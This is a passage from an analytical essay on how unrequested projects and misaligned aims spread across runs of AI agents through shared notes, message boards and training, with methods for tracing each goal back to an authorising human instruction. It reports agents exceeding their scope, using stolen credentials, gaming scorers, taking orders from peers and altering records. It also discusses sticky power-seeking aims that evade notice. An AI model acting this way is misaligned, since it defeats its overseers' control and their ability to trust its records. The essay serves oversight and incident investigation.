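Mallen's central claim is that aims involving long-term influence tend to spread, unlike most ideas in a run's notes, because an AI with such an aim has a reason to make future runs share it. In a 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Mallen calls these aims "sticky" because every run that adopts one adds to the labour available to pursue it.

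Small differences in stickiness matter in a long chain. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of deleting the plugin note, and the project ends when the note goes. The chance that the note survives the 34 runs from night 7 to night 40 is

0.95³⁴ ≈ 0.17.

If the note also includes an instruction for later runs to keep it at the top of the file, and this cuts the risk of deletion to 1% per run, its chance of survival rises to 0.99³⁴ ≈ 0.71. Notes with instructions like this will therefore be over-represented among those an investigator finds on night 40, whatever the first run was trying to do.

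An ordinary aim gets much of the same advantage when the harness has every run read and update the notes, so a plan for a plugin system can last a long time even if no run seeks influence.

Mallen defines long-term memory as a way to write and later read information that persists across many tasks, perhaps for as long as the AI is in use. If a few runs share notes for one short task, those notes are only working memory. Codebases and workplace chat can serve as long-term memory even if nobody designed them for it. The library's notes fall between working and long-term memory, since they concern one assignment but last for forty nights.

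This is also why tests before release could miss the problem. The aim might first arise when the AI receives an unusually ambitious task in real use. A developer could invent a large store of memories for a test, but would find it hard to imitate a long history in which each run affected what the next one kept.

In a 2026 post, Mallen answers the objection that current models are stateless by pointing out that one run can affect what another reads. For example, an agent might continue a bad habit it finds in a shared codebase, spreading the habit even though no run planned to. Mallen also considers more drastic routes, in which an agent gains control of the systems that other agents run on.

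This matters only if a run takes up the aim and writes it where other runs will read it, and enough of those runs act on it and pass it on instead of ignoring or reporting it. In the dangerous version, the runs must also carry out long plans without being noticed. Mallen thought current AIs were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning for this to be likely yet, but considered it the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developer.

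The earlier post called the risk speculative and said there were no clear examples. The later one gives the example of a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often referred to itself as MechaHitler on the social network X. A character trait spread through public posts in that case, but it organised no work over several runs, so the example is little evidence about projects.

### The dispute over what notes can carry

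One commenter on the earlier post doubted that memory would favour dangerous aims. Training also tries out many behaviours and keeps the successful ones, and the commenter expected this selection to be stronger than any selection among written notes. The commenter concluded that if training has not produced a power-seeking model, notes are unlikely to, and that in the near term they should more often spread sloppy work or cheating. Mallen replied that a dangerous aim could arise without being the easiest one to find. It might come from an especially ambitious task, or from the model's reflection on what it is trying to achieve.

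The commenter also argued that selection would favor aims that produce results sooner over longer-term ones. Judging a memory by its effect on a six-month project takes six months, which leaves little time for many rounds of selection. Mallen pointed out that in training, almost nothing a run does has effects after the exercise ends, apart from changes to the model itself, so there is little reason to plan further ahead. In real use, the work remains and future runs can continue it.

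The commenter accepted that this could make long-term thinking more natural, but doubted that notes could turn a model such as Claude or GPT into a schemer while the model itself stayed fixed. The commenter thought that even a deliberate search for such notes would probably fail with current models. Mallen agreed that good results from training reduce the risk, but did not think they reduced it below the risk of scheming that starts in training. Another participant added that a company might have many versions of a model learning separately on different work, and that a few that went wrong could influence the rest even if most stayed harmless.

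These objections are much weaker against a plugin system, which a run can keep working on without hostility, secrecy or patience. The commenter also expected that less dangerous aims could spread through notes. Both sides accept that notes can pass on some aims, but they disagree about how harmful those aims can be.

### Handing over the work

The July message board provides better evidence than either post. The agent that founded the main board was nearing the end of its budget when the newcomer with the same task asked for its full notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. According to Wijk and colleagues, the newcomer called the founder its predecessor in its reasoning, and it skipped one inspection because it saw in the notes that the founder had already done it.

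The newcomer went on to organise hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others. A few of its early assignments were about legitimate ways to solve its own test, but most were about the wider problem of getting the scorer to accept results.

The hand-off is weaker evidence than it looks. Both agents had the same test, so even without the notes, the newcomer would probably have looked for a way to pass. The founder was also still running hours later, so the two overlapped, unlike the runs that worked on the library on successive nights.

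Two other episodes show more clearly that one agent can set an aim and others can pursue it. On the morning of 9 July, the founder asked the board whether anyone had login credentials for Hugging Face, because it had seen a restricted dataset there that might be useful. The newcomer does not seem to have made this a priority, but other agents searched for credentials. Almost 26 hours after the request, one of them found some that worked, which led to the attack.

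The other episode concerns the experiment to learn about the scorer, which its inventor abandoned shortly before submitting. Several agents tried versions of it on the morning of 9 July, and then the work largely stopped. The newcomer later read their reports, put new agents in charge and had them recruit volunteers that were about to run out of budget. Early on 11 July, one volunteer obtained part of the information they wanted, with a dozen or more agents offering help. The written reports allowed the project to resume after a period when hardly any agents were working on it.

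### How quickly agents joined the attack

Of the 533 agents active on the board in the peak period, over 90% joined the attack on Hugging Face. The share taking part was only about 20% until one agent showed early on 11 July that the attack could work, and then it rose quickly. Some agents may have helped only briefly before moving on.

The 533 are agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them, or at least 480, took part. If the total of 700 attackers uses the same definition of taking part, then at most about 220 of the other 670 or so agents that used the board took part, or about a third. Agents that found the board during the attack also joined very quickly, so many of the others had probably stopped running before it began.

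The speed of recruitment alone doesn't show whether the board gave agents a new aim or a new way to pursue the one they had. We would expect fast recruitment if agents take up aims by reading about them. But a promising discovery would also attract agents already stuck on the same problem, and nearly all of those in the busiest hour wanted information about the scorer.

The agents' reasons for joining are slightly more informative. In the sample of 100 agents from that hour, an AI model tagged 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials and 44 as exploring opportunistically. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something interesting to share. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Its first reason came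 from its own test and its second from the other agents.

Some agents on the board also did not need its help. In an interview with Patel, *Ajeya Cotra – Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Cotra said that a small minority had solvable tests. One of them solved its test as intended and then used the answer to confirm that a shortcut would work for the others.

Agents also sometimes treated the board as an authority. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email, saying it was likely to be unwelcome or manipulative, and the first agent complied. OpenAI's instructions to these agents had not given the board this authority. Posts were therefore changing what agents thought they were allowed to do, which makes it more plausible that posts could also change the agents'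 goals.

### Patel's "civilizations"

Patel places these events in a longer history of three "civilizations". The first was the agents that used the old board before it was erased, and the second was those that attacked Hugging Face. The third was agents on a newer model that found the second group's board after 12 July and then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Patel compares the founder and the newcomer to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and describes the third group as inheriting the research of an earlier, less capable group.

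Because of the erasure, it is doubtful that the second group inherited the work from the first, except through the model's training. The messages remained between the second group and the third, but the model changed, so a shared model can't easily explain why the third group took up the same work. Cotra told Patel that, going by OpenAI's timeline, the third group finished one of the projects the earlier agents had failed to complete. But Cotra and the other investigators had not studied that episode, and the third group may have finished the project because it was useful for their own tests.

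Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) calls Patel's label controversial and points out that the exchanges look eerily like people talking because models communicate with the outside world in English. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, a blog post that treats the affair as mainly a systems problem, objects to phrases such as "giddy with excitement" and prefers the dry style of a crash report. Patel replies to such criticism that the agents' behaviour makes no sense without the language of intention and collaboration.

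The view doesn't depend on who is right about this. For a chain to have a project in the sense used here, its traces must affect what later runs work on, and those runs must leave traces with a similar effect. Neither condition requires consciousness or will. Nobody thinks a chain letter wants anything, but one that promises good luck to anyone who copies it can circulate for years.

### What the view predicts

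If the traces carry the project, removing them should end it. Suppose someone removes the plugin notes and the half-built code from the library and starts a new run with the original instruction. The run should go back to tests and bug reports. If it soon proposed a plugin system again, the project could not have depended on the old notes.

On this view, the project should also be able to continue after the assignment changes. If the notes stay and the new instruction is to translate the documentation, at least some plugin work should continue. One night might not be enough to tell, since a run could obey the new instruction but leave the plugin note for its successors. In July, agents with different target programs joined the same projects, but this was a much smaller change than the one in the library, because they were all trying to pass the same kind of test.

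Finally, projects should vary from chain to chain. Among twenty copies of the library started from night 1, one chain might build a plugin system, another might redesign the settings file, and many might add nothing. Each chain should mostly stick with whatever it took up, because its runs read the same notes. Variety alone would be weak evidence, since a model that picked a random side project every night would also produce it.

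The July board had examples of both copying and independent invention. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, a second agent made one because the main list had become too long. Wijk and colleagues believe it had the idea independently, although the dates alone would suggest that it copied the first agent. About eight hours after that, another agent inspected a recently created mailbox and copied the design, noting in its reasoning that this was a new convention.

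## The view that the project comes from the model's training

Two agents that invent the same mailbox without copying each other may do so because they run on the same model. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, and every run uses the same weights. On this view, training gave the model habits that lead it to start certain projects wherever it works. The instruction is only an occasion to start them, and some other run would have begun the work recorded in the notes anyway.

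If so, the events of night 6 would explain little about why the plugin system exists. A model that tends to make software more general would sooner or later propose something similar, and if a maintainer deleted the note, a later run would write another.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its training records after the July incident. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts very many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

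In some of these tasks, OpenAI switches on a collaboration tool that lets an agent start a few helper agents, give them work and exchange messages with them. OpenAI found rare cases in which agents without the tool communicated anyway. Typically, one agent left a note in storage that others could reach, either as a memory aid or to test the storage. Another agent found the note, inferred that other agents were present, and began leaving messages there. In an invented example that OpenAI calls highly representative, an agent posts its answer to question 12 of a test and asks for the answer to question 19.

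OpenAI believes this began when the model generalised from the official tool. Working with others had helped where the tool was available, so the model tried it elsewhere. Training then reinforced the improvised version, which probably made the model more likely to think of a message board in July.

An experiment in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives some outside support for the first step. After training in collaboration, three small open models each improved their average score on all seven collaboration tasks left out of the training. But those tasks required agents to work together, so the experiment measured whether skill at collaborating carried over to new tasks. OpenAI's claim is about the inclination to collaborate, since its agents looked for collaborators without being asked.

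The review also found that agents explored parts of their environment outside the task, especially when a tool or connection they expected was missing or broken. Some earned reward for it. One agent, told to recreate a software library it could not see, obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. This exploration became more frequent over the part of a training run that OpenAI charted. That run contributed to the research model behind most of the July activity.

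Unauthorised communication followed a different pattern in one of the runs behind the same model. Its overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI plotted the serious cases on an enlarged scale, which suggests they remained a small part of the total. Training therefore seems to have changed what agents did when they communicated, rather than how often they communicated. This is what one would expect if a message that obtains an answer raises an agent's score and an idle one does not.

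This evidence does not prove that reward produced the habits. The model was also becoming more capable over the same period, and a more capable agent will succeed at more of what it tries. OpenAI found the cases by having AI monitors read the agents' reasoning, after tuning the monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in July. Such a search finds precursors of that behaviour but could easily miss other habits. A stronger test would repeat part of the training on the same tasks but withhold reward from attempts that used probing or improvised channels.

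### A second channel between runs

In a comment on the incident's timeline, Willison (2026) suspected it was key to what went wrong that the first message board appeared during the training of a new model. Tracing a project is difficult because weights can carry something from one run to another.

In the notation used earlier, a run chooses its action as a = π(o, m, Q). The policy π depends on the weights, usually written θ. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a run changes the weights by

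Δθ = η · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | o, m, Q)

where R is how far the run's score exceeded the average and η sets the size of the step. The remaining factor is the direction in which the weights have to move to make the run's actions more likely.

Suppose a training run finds a note on the board, uses it and passes its task. The update makes all of that run's actions more likely, including checking shared storage for notes and leaving any note of its own, whether or not leaving it helped. The next run is stateless, since it begins with an empty context and nothing from the earlier run appears in o or m. But it isn't independent of the runs before it, because the update slightly changed its policy.

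The erasure of 6 July therefore separated the two groups of agents less than it seemed to, because OpenAI wiped the board but kept the weights it had trained while the board existed. An investigator who checked only files and messages would conclude that the July agents had inherited nothing from the earlier group.

Whatever the agents inherited through the weights seems to have been fairly general. The July agents used a different method to leave messages than the May agents had. After discovering that it could write to the repository, the founder of the main board took about seven hours to realise that it could contact other agents that way, and it reasoned about this as a new idea. It would probably have realised this sooner if the weights had held anything like a memory of the old board. However, Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain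 too little context, and they suggest that the agents may have shared some context because they ran on the same or similar models. Similar tasks could also explain this.

OpenAI could measure the effect by taking saved copies of the model from before and after the first board appeared and giving each an impossible task and an empty repository. The later copy would also have had more training of every other kind, so a fair comparison would need a second model trained for just as long with agents that really could not reach one another. Outsiders can't run these tests because OpenAI stopped running the research model on 25 July and restricted access to its weights. Wijk and colleagues were never able to query it.

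In most chains in ordinary use, one night's run can't affect the next through the model's weights, because the weights don't change while the model works. The library's forty runs could share a habit from training, but one run could not pass a new habit to another through the weights. That would change if the developer replaced the model with a version trained on records of the earlier nights, or on public code that included the library. A plugin proposal might then reappear after somebody had deleted every note about it.

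### A habit of starting projects, or a leaning towards one

A model might take on whatever extra work its surroundings suggest, or it might be drawn to plugin systems in particular. Suppose 18 of 20 fresh copies of the library start some project that nobody requested. That is a strong habit, but it doesn't yet show a preference for any one project. For that, we can ask how likely it is that two random draws from the 18 chains give the same kind of project, which is

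Σ qᵢ²

where qᵢ is the share of the 18 that chose project i. If the chains divide evenly among six kinds of project, the chance is about 0.17. If 15 build plugin systems and the other three each build something different, it is about 0.70, and the model clearly leans towards plugin systems in that setting.

OpenAI's findings about training nearly all concern habits. An agent that persists, probes its surroundings and looks for company could end up working on almost anything. The closest they come to a particular project is an incident on 13 May, when an agent in training was looking for a missing file. It reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face, so it searched there and used somebody else's access token to try to find the file. This closely resembles what happened in July, but researchers commonly publish such datasets on Hugging Face, so many capable agents looking for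 one would search there.

A habit can also be very weak in each run and still produce a project somewhere. Suppose that one run in 5,000 would think of founding a message board. The chance that at least one of the library's forty runs does so is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.8%

whereas among 20,000 runs it is about 98%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, so the appearance of a board there is compatible with a model that hardly ever makes one. Once a board existed, other agents only had to find it, and even then some refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw what the others were doing and reasoned "We should not."

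### Would other models do the same?

Everything a model does comes from its weights in some sense, so the view is informative only as a comparison between models. It predicts that, in the same setting, fresh runs of the same model will start similar projects and models with different training will start different ones.

Nearly all the attacking agents in July ran on the research model, which was trained in persistence and collaboration. This is little evidence for the view without the number of agents launched on each model and their budgets, because if OpenAI was mainly testing the research model, most of the attackers would have run on it whatever its training. OpenAI reports that the agents that reused earlier agents' material on 19 July ran on a different internal model, which counts slightly against the view. But both models came from the same company, and similar training may have given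 them the same habits.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models from different companies that same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). There were no cases in the other five models' 44 runs.

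The runs were not independent, so the gap may not reflect a difference between models. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing what it had left behind, and later agents found and used this material. Some of the nine runs may therefore have followed an earlier run's example. AISI also traces most of the activity to a single agent. Faulty prompts led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits, although in other runs the agent misbehaved even with the instructions it needed for the intended solution.

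An Anthropic model left messages for its peers, which also counts against the idea that OpenAI's training was peculiar. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour appearing at several developers suggests something stubborn. A defender of the view can answer that the leading companies all train agents on long tasks with automatic graders, so their models pick up the same habits. That may well be right, but it makes the view much harder to test, because few models without such training are as capable, and perhaps any capable agent stuck on a hard problem looks for help.

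Comparing successive models from one company avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, run after changes that ranged from the data in early training to the grading in reinforcement learning. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that changes in training can weaken such habits, though OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, which could account for some of the drop if the flags relied on that reasoning. The flags were also for misconduct, so a run that quietly worked on a harmless plugin system might not have raised one.

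### Who chooses the content

One objection is that a habit doesn't determine a particular project. An agent with an urge to find collaborators need not study a scorer, and one with an urge to improve software need not choose a plugin system. Someone still has to choose the project, and in the library the run on night 6 made that choice. Training might explain why the model's runs are so enterprising, but the project would start with that run.

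The best reply is that a habit and a setting can together determine a project's content. Someone who can't ignore a dripping tap will fix one in any house they stay in, and it would be odd to ask who gave them that project. In July, persistent agents had tests they could not pass and a paper describing a strict scorer, so it is hardly surprising that so many of them worked on the scorer. Training can also supply the content directly, as Nachkov and colleagues suspected when their agent kept writing calculators.

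The reply is weaker when the setting leaves many projects open. If 15 of the 18 enterprising copies of the library build plugin systems, the note on night 6 was merely the first of its kind. If the copies are spread across six kinds of project, training explains why each chain has an extra project, but this chain spent months on plugins because of what a single run happened to write.

Even then, later runs have to act on what they read, and their tendency to do so may also come from training. OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident, one of which is that agents adopted one another's goals. One agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had asked only for the test target, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI is now building training exercises to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.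 If the exercises work, a run that finds the plugin note on night 7 should be more likely to ignore it and go back to fixing bugs.

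## Tracing each goal back to the words that set it

An investigator can find out where the aim of each piece of work on the library came from, even without knowing what led the run on night 6 to propose a plugin system. *Goal provenance* is the recorded chain from a piece of work back to the words that first set its aim. Most of the tracing is clerical, but at a few points someone has to judge what an instruction covers.

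### Building the graph

*PROV-DM*, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a vocabulary for such records. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or an idea. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. In the library, each nightly run is an activity, and the instruction, notes and commits are entities. The agents are the human maintainer and the coding agent.

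An entity has fixed aspects, so each version of a file is a separate entity, and the record can show which version of the notes a run read. It also helps to treat each line that states an aim as its own entity. A notes file usually mixes bug fixes with plans, so if the graph treated the whole file as one entity, every later commit would appear to come from all of it.

The first step is to record every instruction, note, file version and action, along with the run that used or produced it. In PROV's notation, two of the library's records would be

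wasGeneratedBy(plugin-line, run-6)

used(run-7, plugin-line)

The next step is to link each item to whatever it came from (wasDerivedFrom) and whoever wrote it (wasAttributedTo). Software can log only part of this. W3C notes that using one thing while making another isn't enough for derivation, as when a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. If the run on night 12 reads the plugin line and then fixes a date bug, the run used the line, but the fix doesn't derive from it. The standard leaves open how to decide such cases.

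The investigator then picks a commit and follows the links back. A commit from night 29 might lead to a task-list entry from night 28 ("plugin loader: handle missing files"), then to a list of remaining steps from night 7, and then to "next: build a plugin system". If no earlier text mentions plugins, that line is the first statement of the aim. Finally, the investigator labels the aim's origin as a human, outside content or a run, in this case "run, night 6".

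*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the vocabulary to AI agents, so that the graph represents prompts, model calls, model responses and tool uses separately. Its test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for which a language model chooses among control options layer by layer. There can be thousands of layers, and each decision feeds into the next. A query can trace a decision back through the scores the model saw and its previous decision to the original sensor data and the scientist's set-up. The live link between printer and simulation was still under development, so the researchers ran their queries on a workflow that imitated it.

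Some links in such a graph are more reliable than others. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish links that software logs as events happen, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares. They consider declared links the weakest. In the library, software can log that run 7 opened the notes, but a person or model has to infer that a commit came from the plugin line. A commit message that reads "as the maintainer requested" is only a declaration and may be wrong. The survey found no benchmark that tests a complete chain of provenance, so there is no standard measure of how often tracing reaches the right origin.

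### Causal descent and authorising descent

The trace can go back further than night 6. The run that wrote the plugin line had also read the nightly instruction, so every commit in the library can be traced causally to the maintainer's words. The same is true of any chain that a human started, so causal history alone can't separate assigned work from self-originated work.

This limits a kind of check that makes sense within a single run. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a guard that checks for a path from each proposed action back to the context the agent received. If an agent makes up a value or uses an irrelevant tool, no valid path should exist. But by night 7 the plugin line is part of the context, so plugin work has a path, and a guard that checked only for such a path would allow it.

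Tracing a goal also means judging, at each link, whether the old aim covered the new one. A new aim is *required* if the agent can't achieve the old one without it, as when the tests won't run until someone updates the test software. It is *permitted* if the old aim left the choice to the agent and the new one stays within the job, such as renaming a confusing variable in a function under repair. It is *merely prompted* if the old aim led to it without covering it. "Permitted" here refers to what the instruction covers, not what the agent's software settings allow.

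PROV's delegation relation (actedOnBehalfOf) records that one agent acted for another, but not whether the other agent asked it to. W3C defines delegation broadly enough to include agents that assign authority to themselves, and even "altruistic initiative by the representative agent". A run that built plugins as an unrequested favour to the maintainer could therefore count as acting on the maintainer's behalf.

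A good reason for a project also doesn't authorize it. Suppose it's true, as recorded in the notes from night 6, that most similar libraries have plugins. That supports adding plugins but doesn't give anyone permission to spend a month on them. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for single actions in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. They label each item in an agent's context separately for each choice it might affect. Under a scheme like theirs, a stranger's bug report could properly determine which function the agent repairs but not which project it starts. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, rules out using the software's evidence graph as proof of permission.

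A commit has an authorising path if at least one line of descent from a human instruction consists entirely of required or permitted links. If a(e) is 1 for such a link and 0 for a merely prompted one, then for a commit c

A(c) = max over paths p of [ min over links e in p of a(e) ]

Taking the minimum means one bad link breaks a path. Since a commit can have several sources, taking the maximum makes one good path enough.

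Requirement carries through a chain of links in a way that permission doesn't. If fixing a bug requires a change to the parser, and that change requires a new test file, then fixing the bug requires the test file. But a run might fix a bug, tidy the surrounding module, generalize it, and end up with a plugin system. Each step could look acceptable from the one before, though few people would say that an instruction to fix bugs permits building a plugin system. When a path contains several permitted links, the investigator should therefore also compare the final aim directly with the human's words.

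### The library's 300 commits

Of the library's 300 commits, 180 trace directly to a reported bug or a failing test, and another 15 were work that those fixes needed, such as updating the test software. These 195 have authorising paths. The other 105, the plugin commits, trace only to the line from night 6, which the nightly instruction prompted but did not authorise. So 35% of the commits have no authorising path, although all 300 have a causal one.

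An investigator can easily get this count wrong, because after a few weeks a side project creates work that looks assigned. Suppose that 30 of the 105 commits repaired failing tests that earlier runs had written for the plugin code. The instruction is to keep the tests passing, so an investigator who looked no further than the failing tests would call these commits assigned and report 75 out of 300, or 25%. An investigator who asked why each test exists would trace the work back to night 6.

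Commits are also a rough measure of effort, since one may change a single character and the next a thousand lines. An investigator could apply the same labels to lines of code, running time or money spent, and the share under each label might be quite different.

After finding the plugin line, the investigator should look at everything the run on night 6 read. If that included an open bug report in which someone asked for a way to add features without touching the code, the idea may have come from outside, which would make this a planted project. If nothing the run read suggests anything similar, the investigator keeps the label "run, night 6", though the idea may still have come from the model's training.

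### Two people labelling the same links

Logs can't show whether the link between an old aim and a new one is required, permitted or merely prompted, so at least two people should label the links separately and report how often they agreed. They should see both aims and the text around each, but not be told which project is under suspicion.

Suppose two raters, A and B, label 100 links from the library's graph:

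| | B: required | B: permitted | B: merely prompted | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: required | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| A: permitted | 6 | 12 | 7 | 25 |
| A: merely prompted | 0 | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Total for B | 52 | 22 | 26 | 100 |

They agree on 77 links. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which a standard statistic called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.77 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.63

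Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if the raters assigned the same totals of each label at random, which is 0.50 × 0.52 + 0.25 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Many researchers would accept 0.63, but the disagreements concern the boundary between permitted and merely prompted, which determines whether a path is authorising. The raters agreed on only 19 of the 32 links that at least one of them called merely prompted.

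The raters should label distinct links, not commits. All 105 plugin commits depend on the single link from the instruction to the line on night 6. Two raters who disagreed only about that link would disagree about 35% of the commits. If they agreed about it, counting commits would record one shared judgement as 105 agreements. It would be more informative to list the few links that the most work depends on and give both raters' reasons for their labels.

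AI models could label many more links. But two copies of the same model would probably apply the same notion of what a coding job includes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that a label is right. Even research on provenance sometimes lacks an independent second coder. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had none for the works they surveyed, so they report no agreement figure.

### Tracing messages and orders in July

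Wijk and colleagues did extensive causal tracing on the July message board. They found a definite or probable writer for 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages. Their coverage of the activity itself was lower because the transcripts had gaps. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since with one miss in 100 the true share could be as low as about 95%.

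A reset had erased one agent's record of sending two of the 100 messages, so asking it who wrote them would have been little use. In its reasoning, the agent remarked on seeing messages it had written but did not remember.

The results depended heavily on which records were available and how hard people searched. The investigators searched their first 285 or so transcripts for the writers of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and found three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail and found six. A missing link may therefore mean only that nobody has looked hard enough, so there is reason to be cautious about concluding that a commit has no authorising path.

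To see how orders spread, the investigators sampled 30 agents at random and traced the assignments they had received. Nine had at some point held an assignment that descended from one agent, the newcomer that had taken over the founder's notes. That result is compatible with a true share of about 17% to 48%.

This tree of assignments gives some evidence of what caused each goal, but an agent may receive an assignment and do little about it. To estimate influence, the investigators had an AI model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each message changed what its reader did. Those ratings are inferences and probably noisy, and they don't show whether the newcomer had any authority to give orders.

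The search for Hugging Face credentials can be traced in the same way. The investigators infer that the agent that found working credentials probably got its assignment from another coordinator, because its reasoning includes a remark about whom to report to. The founder's attempt to pass OpenAI's test seems to have led to its post of 9 July, which in turn led to the search as a whole. That links OpenAI's prompt causally to the attack. But the prompt restricted each agent to one vulnerability in one target program, so the authorisation ended at the founder's post, if not before.

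The founder was also an unreliable source on how the board began. It apparently believed that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and did not fully understand that it had inspired them.

### Broken and misleading links

Paraphrase is likely to be a common problem in ordinary chains. The "plugin system" of night 6 might become "extension points" by night 14 and "finish the loader" by night 25. Searching for "plugin" would then miss much of the work, and searching for "loader" would date the origin 19 nights too late. Possible remedies are to give each goal a fixed identifier that later notes have to copy, or to keep the original line next to every rewording so that readers can check whether the meaning has changed.

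It can also be unclear who wrote a note. In the library, every run might commit under the same account, which could be the maintainer's own. Agents on the July board used handles, and the investigators were at first unsure whether each handle always referred to the same agent, though it usually did. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response, and agents began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages, under 1% of the board's 63,000 non-file messages.

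Such a signature shows only that messages came from the holder of a particular key, not who the holder is or what the holder is allowed to ask others to do. One agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. It is better for the harness to stamp every write with the run's identity, so that the record of authorship doesn't depend on anything the model writes.

A more serious error occurs when later runs mistake an earlier run's idea for a human requirement. A run's note, "Next: build a plugin system", might become a checklist item on night 9, and on night 15 a run tidying the notes might put the checklist under the heading "Requirements". To prevent this, runs should keep an aim's origin label whenever they rewrite it, unless a human makes a new statement about the aim.

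*PROVISO* (2026), a paper on agent security, has a related rule that anything an agent writes after reading outside content inherits the outside origin. A similar rule would be too blunt for the plugin line, because every run after night 6 reads that line and all the later bug fixes would inherit its label. Labels in the library therefore have to depend on the aim of the work.

Labels would probably help investigators more than they would restrain the runs. In 450 controlled tasks, Liao and colleagues compared what open models did with trusted and untrusted evidence. The actions differed in 5.4% of cases with competing evidence and 1.7% with supporting evidence. The models responded to wording about a source's authority, but untrusted evidence still influenced them.

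Human edits are also hard to interpret. A maintainer might correct a spelling mistake in the plugin note, or merge a batch of commits that happens to include some plugin code. The log shows that a person handled the text, but not what they meant to approve. The easiest remedy is to have the maintainer choose, at each merge, between accepting the code and approving more work of the same kind.

The date of an approval also matters. Suppose that after night 20, when the chain has made 45 of its 105 plugin commits, the maintainer writes "plugins look good, carry on". The 60 later commits then have an authorising path, and the share without one falls to 45 of 300 commits, or 15%. The origin label doesn't change, because a run still introduced the project.

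Finally, agents may alter the records. Wijk and colleagues found signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small tests that were easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden cases. A developer can reduce the risk by storing logs where agents can't reach them and making any later change detectable. None of the system descriptions that Wang and colleagues reviewed established such protection. A second, independent record also helps. In July, investigators could compare the board's contents with the transcripts of the agents that had written them.

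### Which records to keep

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) identify three kinds of information that investigators need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. They recommend that developers and the organisations using the agents retain this information and provide it on request. Public incident databases usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning.

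For a chain of runs, the activity log has to cover what each run read as well as what it wrote. Version control, which most software projects already use, records changes to files but not who opened them, so it can show when the plugin line appeared but not whether the run on night 7 read it. The log also needs the full text of every prompt, including prompts the user never sees. Without the planner's prompt, the AI features in the retro game maker would look self-originated.

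Software that replaces a conversation with a summary should also keep the original, along with any notes that a later run deletes. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell a garbled request from a new idea. Exact times for each action would have spared the July investigators a lot of estimation.

These records have to last as long as the project. If the library's host deletes logs after 30 days, by night 40 the logs from before about night 10 are gone. Version history would still contain the plugin line and might identify the run that wrote it, but the investigator could no longer check whether the idea came from a web page or a bug report.

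Some gaps are inevitable, so it helps if the log makes them visible. *Agent libOS* includes a completeness check that lists the required parts of a record and identifies missing evidence. With a similar check for the library, an investigator could report how many commits have an authorising path, how many have none, and how many have records too incomplete to tell.

Keeping so many records raises privacy problems, since prompts and tool results can contain personal information. Ezell and colleagues say that balancing privacy with rigorous investigation needs further work. Some of the most useful records are less sensitive, including the model version, the harness and its settings. Without these, nobody could faithfully rerun night 7 with the plugin line removed.

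## Removing the traces and seeing whether the project stops

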